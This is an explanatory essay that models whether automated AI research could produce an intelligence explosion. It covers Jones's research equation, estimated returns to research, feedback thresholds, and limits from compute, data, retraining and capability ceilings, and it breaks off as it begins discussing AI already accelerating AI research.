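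The stall lasts only as long as the first algorithm stays the same. If researchers double A₁ while A₂ is 100, overall efficiency nearly doubles, from 0.99 to 1.96. By then, everyone would have a strong reason to work on the first algorithm, including people whose other work AI had taken over. The length of the stall would depend on why AI couldn't improve that algorithm. The delay might be short if AI merely lacked practice, but it could be much longer if each test required a full-scale training run.

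The formula also illustrates Ord's point that a narrow measure can rise without limit while a broader one does not, since A only approaches 1 as A₂ goes to infinity. He adds that some fields might lack the data needed to train the relevant skills, especially those that rely on knowledge hard to put into words or specific to a particular setting.

An intelligence explosion limited to a few abilities could still lead to a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. A model with such an algorithm could pick up a new field much as a talented person does, by working in it. This is probably the best reason to expect that superhuman ability in AI research would lead to superhuman ability in other fields, although no one knows whether such an algorithm is attainable.

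## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If AI research soon stops producing gains, it matters much less how far those gains spread to other fields. Advocates of a fast takeoff expect each improvement to speed up the next, while sceptics expect the easy ideas to run out first. Chan and colleagues' model includes both effects. It is a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Much of the disagreement is about which of the model's two exponents, λ or β, is larger.

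### Jones's equation

Jones wanted to explain how research drives economic growth. In the notation that Ord uses, his equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI research, A usually means algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026. L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity.

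The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is normally lower, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make 74 per cent more progress.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer if we divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

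(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.6, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a third, unless more researchers join.

A research group of fixed size therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. If its first doubling of A takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third nearly 28. To keep doubling A every 12 months, the group would have to grow by 68 per cent each time. In Jones's account, a growing population supplied the extra researchers.

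Something closer to a self-reinforcing loop may have existed earlier in history. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which made it possible to feed more people. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Automated research could restart it, with better technology producing more computers to do research instead of more people.

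### Researchers who multiply

Suppose AI does all the research and a fixed amount of computing power, C, is available to run it. The number of AI researchers it can run rises in proportion to A, so the amount of research labour is

L = CA

and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, only A changes. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, because the exponent on A is then positive, and falls if λ is smaller.

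The reason is easier to see from the number of researchers. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the group needs 68 per cent more researchers after each doubling to maintain its pace, but a doubling of efficiency supplies 100 per cent more. With β at 1.0 it would need 138 per cent more, so the extra researchers are not enough. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.8 and a first doubling of 12 months:

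| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20.2 years |

Progress in the first row keeps accelerating and would reach infinity after nearly eight years, but a thousandfold gain takes almost six. So takeoff need not be fast even if λ is greater than β, because its speed also depends on how far λ exceeds β and how long the first doubling takes. If the arrival of millions of AI researchers cut that first doubling to three months, a thousandfold gain would take about a year and a half in the accelerating case and about five years in the decelerating case.

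Ord points out that this is a model of an "efficiency explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Because the model leaves out such gains, it shows how a workforce of AGIs could grow but not how any of them would become superintelligent.

The sharp division between acceleration and slowdown also depends on the form of the equation. Ord suggests that each researcher might become slightly more productive as the total number grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Progress would then follow

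dA/dt = kA log A

which grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. And λ and β need not be constants. If β rises as a field matures, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

### What past research shows

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers also grows steadily, L^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β. It follows that

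growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ / β

Cunningham and colleagues define the return to research as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, the return is 1.5, and fully automated research would accelerate. If efficiency doubled only once, the return is 0.5, and fully automated research would slow down.

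The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in several industries. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the wider finding that steady progress has required more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

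Such findings show that β is above zero, but automated research would still accelerate if β were below λ. Sceptics often leave out this second comparison. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so the return to research was nearly 5. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown by more than 4 per cent a year since the 1930s while productivity has grown by less than 2 per cent, so the return is below a half. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if each doubling of the technology had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated only in chips.

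Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. According to EIG, an American research organisation, Fort and coauthors studied more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth, and found that firms were getting, if anything, more ideas per dollar. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a firm can file more of them without having better ideas. The result is also puzzling, because rising investment in research should then have led to booming growth, and it didn't.

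AI software is the most relevant field, but the data on it are poor. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares methods for estimating returns to research, with software as one of its examples. Cunningham and colleagues cite it and Eth and Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper as evidence that past progress in software and AI algorithms would not have accelerated without some further feedback loop. Eth and Davidson also concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. This is compatible with the first finding, which is about a fixed number of human researchers, because automation would let the research workforce grow with each improvement.

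Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were sceptical in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they showed that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They also estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

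What we can infer from the rising research effort behind each improvement depends on the unit of improvement. On a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each extra point requires roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency or computing power. Suppose research effort and efficiency both triple every year. The return to research is then exactly 1, the borderline between acceleration and slowdown, but each point still takes more research effort every year because the total effort has grown. We should therefore expect the effort per point to rise whether automated research would accelerate or slow down.

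All these estimates have two further weaknesses. The first is that the ratio determines whether progress would accelerate but not how quickly. The ratio is 4/3 if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, but also if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.3. In the second case, doubling times that start at 12 months shorten to 11.2 and then 10.4 months, roughly half the acceleration of the first case.

The other is that AI companies have increased their staff and their computing power together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If computing power contributed half, extra labour alone has a λ of only 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the two combined, which would be below a β of 0.6. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain that the answer depends on whether more careful thought can replace some of the experiments.

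The historical data also come from human researchers, and AI researchers may get different returns. Cunningham and other researchers tested this in a METR study published in July 2026. They had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked to make faster. Contributors to that project suggested that a 1 per cent improvement took about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer.

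This suggests a low λ for these agents, since running them for longer soon stopped helping. It is weak evidence about future agents, because the curve comes from a single run on a single task, and a better model might keep finding improvements well past the point where this one stopped.

### The 15 per cent threshold

The condition that λ must exceed β applies when AI does all the research. At present people still do much of it, so a doubling of efficiency doesn't double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three parts, and find that progress sustains its own acceleration if

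return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

For the first part, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power have each been roughly tripling every year. If efficiency grows as fast as research effort, the return to research is 1.

For the third part, they compare models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power, so doubling computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect, because it lets a developer do twice as much with the same chips.

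No one has measured the second part, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

To sustain the pace of progress when the return to research is 1, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would double the research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

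They then make a rough estimate of the actual effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, so the calculation starts from no effect. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was

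4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 per cent. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the increase would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

Both numbers are fragile. The table shows what happens to them when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
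| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Engineers became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Engineers' work is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

All three alternative growth rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The tenfold rate would reverse their conclusion, but it fits badly with the rest of the calculation. With a slope of 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 ECI points a year even without more computing power. Claude models took well over a year to gain 16 points from efficiency and computing power combined.

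The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and the survey and the 16-point difference relate to different models. Making engineers four times as fast also doesn't make research four times as productive, because experiments still need computing power. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If researchers also account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for engineers raises total effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

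That would put the loop at about a fifth of the strength it needs. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026), a science fiction author and technology forecaster, similarly estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the missing number. They infer from older studies that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. The effect on research as a whole then depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, because a company that spends sensibly will spend most on whatever contributes most. Even at the 30 per cent figure, AI labour would have to take up about half of the budget to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent it would have to take up all of it. AI companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and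 colleagues think it is still low.

But the share is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing used by its coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the past 16 ECI points could therefore be well below the current figure. If engineers gained almost nothing from the first 8 points, the effect of the last 8 would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

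In a note published by METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". It gives some reason to think that self-improvement was not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it is too loose to estimate how many more ECI points that would take.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same threshold from the theory of stability. Burtsev works at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. His question is what happens to a small extra improvement as it goes round the development loop. As in a nuclear chain reaction, it multiplies only if a reproduction number is above 1. The number is

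R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

In the fully automated version of Jones's equation, *a* corresponds to λ and σ to β. If no gains are lost between systems, R is λ/β, the return to research. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, R is 1.33. But if only 70 per cent of each gain reaches the next system, R falls to 0.93 and improvements no longer sustain each other. AI researchers could therefore be good enough in principle to start an explosion, but their company could prevent it by being too slow or careless in using their results. Some of those losses would be easy to fix, so a company could also cross the threshold by improving its procedures, without a better model.

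R does not include the overall speed of research. More staff or money speeds up everything, including how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress can therefore be fast without being self-amplifying, and vice versa.

Imagine two companies. The first has a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.8, so R is 0.75, but it is so well funded that its first doubling of efficiency takes only three months. The second has a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.6, so R is 1.33, but its first doubling takes two years. The first company achieves a thousandfold gain in about five years, while the second needs more than eleven. Each doubling takes the first company longer than the last, though anyone comparing the two companies' results in the early years would think the first was having the intelligence explosion. The second company's doublings get faster, and it overtakes the first within four years of reaching its own thousandfold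 gain.

So we can't settle this by looking at how steeply benchmark scores are rising. AI could improve very quickly because companies keep buying more chips, even with R well below 1. Just after R passes 1, progress would still look ordinary, because each improvement would lead to one only slightly larger. Burtsev argues that researchers should instead measure whether each gain in AI's research ability produces a larger gain in the next round.

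The length of the development cycle also limits how fast improvements can amplify. However much a company spends on research, an extra improvement can grow at most R-fold per cycle. If R is 1.33 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is about 1.8-fold a year. To amplify faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

Burtsev illustrates the possibilities with simulations that start in 2026. Without any feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years. He then adds feedback of different strengths:

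| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Highest R reached | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev placed AGI halfway to a fixed limit on capability and superintelligence four-fifths of the way there. He chose the strengths of feedback to produce different kinds of result, so these figures are not forecasts. The 72 years in the first row follow from his assumption that progress becomes extremely hard near the limit. A major discovery could move that limit and start a new period of acceleration.

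In the third row, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below 1 well before AGI. The move from AGI to superintelligence therefore happens without self-amplification, yet it takes about 12 years instead of 72. So self-improvement can save decades even when R is below 1. Only the last row is a fast takeoff, and it requires an R far above 1.

Companies can also pass the threshold together when none of them would pass it alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement at a company leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at a competitor, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If two such companies each make one unit of improvement, each has 1.1 units in the next cycle. Alone, each would have only 0.7, which is too little to sustain the process. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three organisations that share their advances freely get from AGI to superintelligence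 in 2.8 years. Three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though they put more effort into research.

Hanson argues that leaks and trade keep any one project from getting far ahead, but the same sharing could also push the whole field over the threshold. A company that measured only its own feedback loop would underestimate how close the field was to that threshold.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general mathematics of such networks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one kind of research can speed up another, and a growing economy can pay for more of both. They put these effects in a table, or matrix, and use it to calculate a single number for the strength of the whole network. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if that number is above 1, even if every loop is too weak to accelerate growth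 by itself.

The calibration of 15 and 9 per cent leaves out most of this network. It doesn't count the revenue from better AI that pays for more chips and data, and it doesn't separate making models cheaper to train from making them cheaper to run, though each kind of progress can help the other. These loops would make acceleration easier to sustain, but those that run through revenue would probably take longer because they depend on building new data centres and chip factories.

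## What could stop improvement before superintelligence

Even if each improvement in AI research leads to a larger one, the process could end before it produces a superintelligence. Each round of improvement might require a minimum amount of time, computing power or data might run short, or the AI's design might limit what it can do.

### How short a round can get

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but a new AI system can't help with research until someone has built it. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps that each last about that long. In AI, each step can take months or years.

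Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the gain in ability that the round brings. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to infinity

Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time and the gains add up to more than any fixed amount. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first million take about 14 years and the total time keeps growing without limit, so ability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about a century, and ability reaches infinity even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

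Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which AI researchers double their own speed after 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months and so on, meets both conditions and reaches infinity at year 4. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published a version of it in 1985. The result changes if no round can take less than three months:

| Speed compared with the start | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
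|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| about a million times | just before 4 | 7.75 |

From year 3.75 onwards, growth with the minimum is merely exponential, at 16-fold a year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double every round for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

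Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips could take decades.

A minimum generation time is a strong argument against infinite growth, but it does little to rule out superintelligence. Suppose that each round of improvement takes three months and raises ability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 10 trillion after six rounds, or 18 months. Nobody knows whether AI research could bring gains like that.

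Ord considers a milder course quite plausible, in which each round raises ability by a fixed percentage. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as ability approaches a ceiling, which gives the curve an S shape. Superintelligence could arrive in any of these phases, or not at all if the ceiling is low.

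He also warns that even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged could make AI research dangerously fast.

It would be hard to tell from a few months of measurements which course we were on. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next, 30 in the third and so on would multiply ability about 300 times in a year, but ability would not become infinite at any date. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Governments could also lengthen those times. If they required a month of testing before a new model took part in research, each cycle of any loop that depends on new models would take at least a month.

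### Research tasks that AI can't do

In the simplest models of automated research, enough weak researchers are equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

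Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the same tasks, but the tasks it can't do hold up the project. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The loop accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

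In his model, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited computing power for running it raises research output to at most about six times what people achieve alone. If AI can do nine-tenths, the limit is about 370 times. The limit rises steeply partly because human researchers move to the remaining tasks. AI never takes over all the tasks in this model, but progress can still accelerate if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough.

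Tadepalli estimates the return to research effort separately for capability and efficiency, with 1 as the threshold for an explosion. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. That figure is best read as a sign of how uncertain the estimates are, and it is probably too high as a forecast because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

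### Computing power for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Millions of automated researchers would have millions of ideas, but the company running them would have no more chips than before to test those ideas.

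How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of computing power. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming that the two start with equal weight:

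| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 1.998 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu apply this to self-improvement. If σ is above 1, progress explodes under the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But then a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

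They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards it. The first estimate was 2.58, which means labour and computing power substitute for each other easily.

But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments near the scale of a leading model each company could afford. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

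The two versions give opposite answers, and the data don't show which is right. For example, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a better test, in which companies would randomly vary researchers' computing budgets. Teams with smaller budgets might produce nearly as much by planning more carefully, or they might fall far behind.

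The main reply is that automated researchers could learn more from smaller experiments. If they can predict how well a new method will work from a training run a thousandth the size of a leading model's, a company can test a thousand methods for the price of one full-scale run. This could remove the bottleneck only if the saving kept growing.

Even a bottleneck that eventually limits progress might leave room for a large burst first. In the table, effort can at most double when σ is 0.5 because computing power has half the weight. If researchers are now the scarcer input and computing power has a weight of only a tenth, effort could grow up to tenfold, which would be enough for the speed-up that Ord warns about.

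Fixed computing power could slow progress in another way. Some algorithms show their advantage only in very large training runs, so researchers may have found them because companies kept building bigger models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says this effect could very plausibly prevent an explosion, though it otherwise argues confidently for one. If progress would have been half as fast without the growth in model size, the return to research is also half the usual estimate, so a return of 1.33 would fall to 0.67, well below the threshold.

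### Retraining

A company may also have to train a new model from scratch before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

The argument starts from a rough estimate that software efficiency has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training runs also have to take half as long. The company can achieve this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same amount. Needing six doublings instead of five lengthens the process by about 20 per cent.

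Five such halvings would cut a 100-day training run to about three days, but they would use up a 32-fold efficiency gain that could have gone into making the model more capable. This works only if the company can spread less and less computation over the same number of chips. Some training steps must happen in sequence, so training has a minimum duration, but today's three months is probably far above it.

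The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly. In a simple model by Forethought, training runs take 100 days when full automation begins, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. Under one set of assumptions, the model reaches infinity after 5 months if new algorithms take effect immediately, and after 16 months if they require retraining. Starting with 30-day runs shortens the 16 months to 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless companies have already shortened their training runs or can improve models a great deal without retraining them.

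So retraining is a good objection to a takeoff that lasts days or weeks, but a much weaker objection to one that lasts a year or two.

### Data from people and the physical world

Today's AI models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed many orders of magnitude more practice. If AI has to collect that much data for every kind of work, superintelligence in almost every field could take decades.

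Forethought replies that automated researchers would first develop a better way of learning. The learning method behind AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A method that learned as efficiently as a person could probably work in many fields too, and would need much less data in each. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

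In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which sets out both sides, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the data a takeoff would require doesn't exist yet. Some of it is in the heads of people who can't fully explain what they do, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time learning to use the data. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

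Reed's argument is strongest for skills that take years to judge. No amount of recording in one year can show which decisions will keep a company successful for twenty years. For most office work, Forethought's estimate seems more reasonable, if companies agree to share their data. Many now refuse because their data gives them an advantage over competitors.

Data could also run short in AI research. Today's models learn about transformers from millions of explanations and programs people have written. If automated researchers invent a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and their successors may understand the new design less well than the old one. Automated researchers will also have to produce training examples better than any expert's, which is harder than copying what experts do.

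Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, but argues that they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that three successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the multiplier on each step's length grows by half every time, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, the steps take 18, about 20 and about 24 months, and progress slows down. Forethought's assumption that the multiplier stays constant is a guess, because nobody has measured how much harder good training data becomes to obtain above human level.

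### Ceilings

If none of these shortages stops the process, ability will eventually reach some kind of ceiling. Ord lists several, shown here roughly from the lowest to the highest:

| What sets the ceiling | How it could stop progress |
|---|---|
| The starting system | The first AGI has a weakness that it can't overcome |
| Training data | Some skills depend on knowledge that nobody has recorded |
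| The type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may use computing power poorly |
| The type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits |
| Available resources | Even perfect technology has only one star's energy to use in our solar system |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unfair game |

The last two are too high to matter here, though some problems leave little room for better thinking. For example, if small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. In any field where the best people are already close to the limit, nothing can far exceed them. But a general superintelligence only has to far exceed people in practically every field, so a few exceptions don't rule it out.

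The lower ceilings could prevent superintelligence, and early progress would give little warning of them. A simple equation for growth towards a ceiling K is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

When A is a hundredth of K, growth is still 99 per cent as fast as it would be with no ceiling. The slowdown becomes obvious only when A is a substantial fraction of K.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the distance to the limits of software as uncertain in their model. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress will be compressed into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years will be. Forethought published this work too, so even some of the best-known defenders of a software explosion expect it to end fairly early. Whether three to ten years of progress would be enough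 depends on how far superintelligence is above AGI.

### From one design to another

A ceiling on one type of algorithm matters less if researchers can switch to another, but small improvements may not get them there. Small adjustments can't turn a piston engine into a jet engine, because most of the machines in between wouldn't work. A process that keeps only changes that help immediately could perfect the piston engine without ever producing a jet engine.

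Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued for years that language models are this kind of dead end. He thinks human-level intelligence requires systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. He has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time accumulates errors. If each token independently has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is

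(1 − e)ⁿ

With one error per 1,000 tokens, only about one answer in 22,000 would get through 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

The second argument now looks weak, because models can detect and correct their mistakes. Without that ability, the 88 hours of work on the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced would have been hopeless. The first argument is harder to assess, because success in mathematics doesn't show that a language model could learn to run a laboratory or look after a child.

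LeCun's doubts are also mainly about reaching human level. If a language model becomes an AGI, he will have been wrong about that, although its design could still stop improving slightly above human level. If AGI requires a new design, people or AI systems will have found one by the time AGI exists, and further improvement will depend on whether that design is extendible in Chalmers's sense.

In either case, a system may be able to design something it couldn't itself become, as people did when they invented the jet engine. Automated researchers could study an entirely different kind of AI, and Forethought expects them to search for new approaches on a massive scale if the present ones stop improving.

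Reed thinks even very good automated researchers would be bad at inventing new approaches. They get the most practice in training on problems with quick, clear scores, and a new design often scores worse than the old one at first. The search could also take a lot of computing power. With the computing power of one leading training run, a company could try 1,000 designs at a thousandth of full scale, but only ten at a tenth. If the best design shows its strengths only at a tenth of full scale, having millions of researchers won't help much unless they can guess which ten to try.

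By definition, an AGI should be able to make such guesses about as well as human researchers. People have changed designs before, most recently from earlier networks to the transformer. So a dead end in one design would more likely delay improvement than stop it permanently, but the delay could be long enough to turn a fast takeoff into a gradual one.

### How much room there is above human level

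Speed, copying and memory are the best reasons to expect any limit on machine intelligence to be high. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. Every copy of a model starts with what the original has learned. People can keep only about four items in mind at once. Some models already accept a million tokens of text, more than all of *War and Peace*, although they use long texts less reliably than short ones.

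None of these advantages requires a new idea about intelligence. An AGI with all three could compare every published paper on a disease in an afternoon, which no research team can do. These advantages might be enough to make it a speed or collective superintelligence in any field where more reading and attempts lead to better answers.

More memory and speed may not lead to better thinking. A larger memory helps a scientist only if they notice which facts belong together, and extra speed doesn't supply that insight. The human brain shows that human-level thought is physically possible, but we know of no similar proof for thought that is far better across practically every field.

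Better judgement than the best people have is possible in at least one demanding activity, the game of Go. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times. But Go has exact rules, and a program can practise it millions of times. It remains unproved that such judgement is possible in science or politics, where neither is true.

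## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies already use their own models to build new ones, so we can test part of the argument without waiting for an AGI. People often confuse three claims: that AI does much of the work of AI research, that it speeds up the research, and that this speedup leads to further speedups. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

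### How much of the work AI does

In November 2026 OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI called Astra the first model with this rating that it had released to outside users. It rated the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

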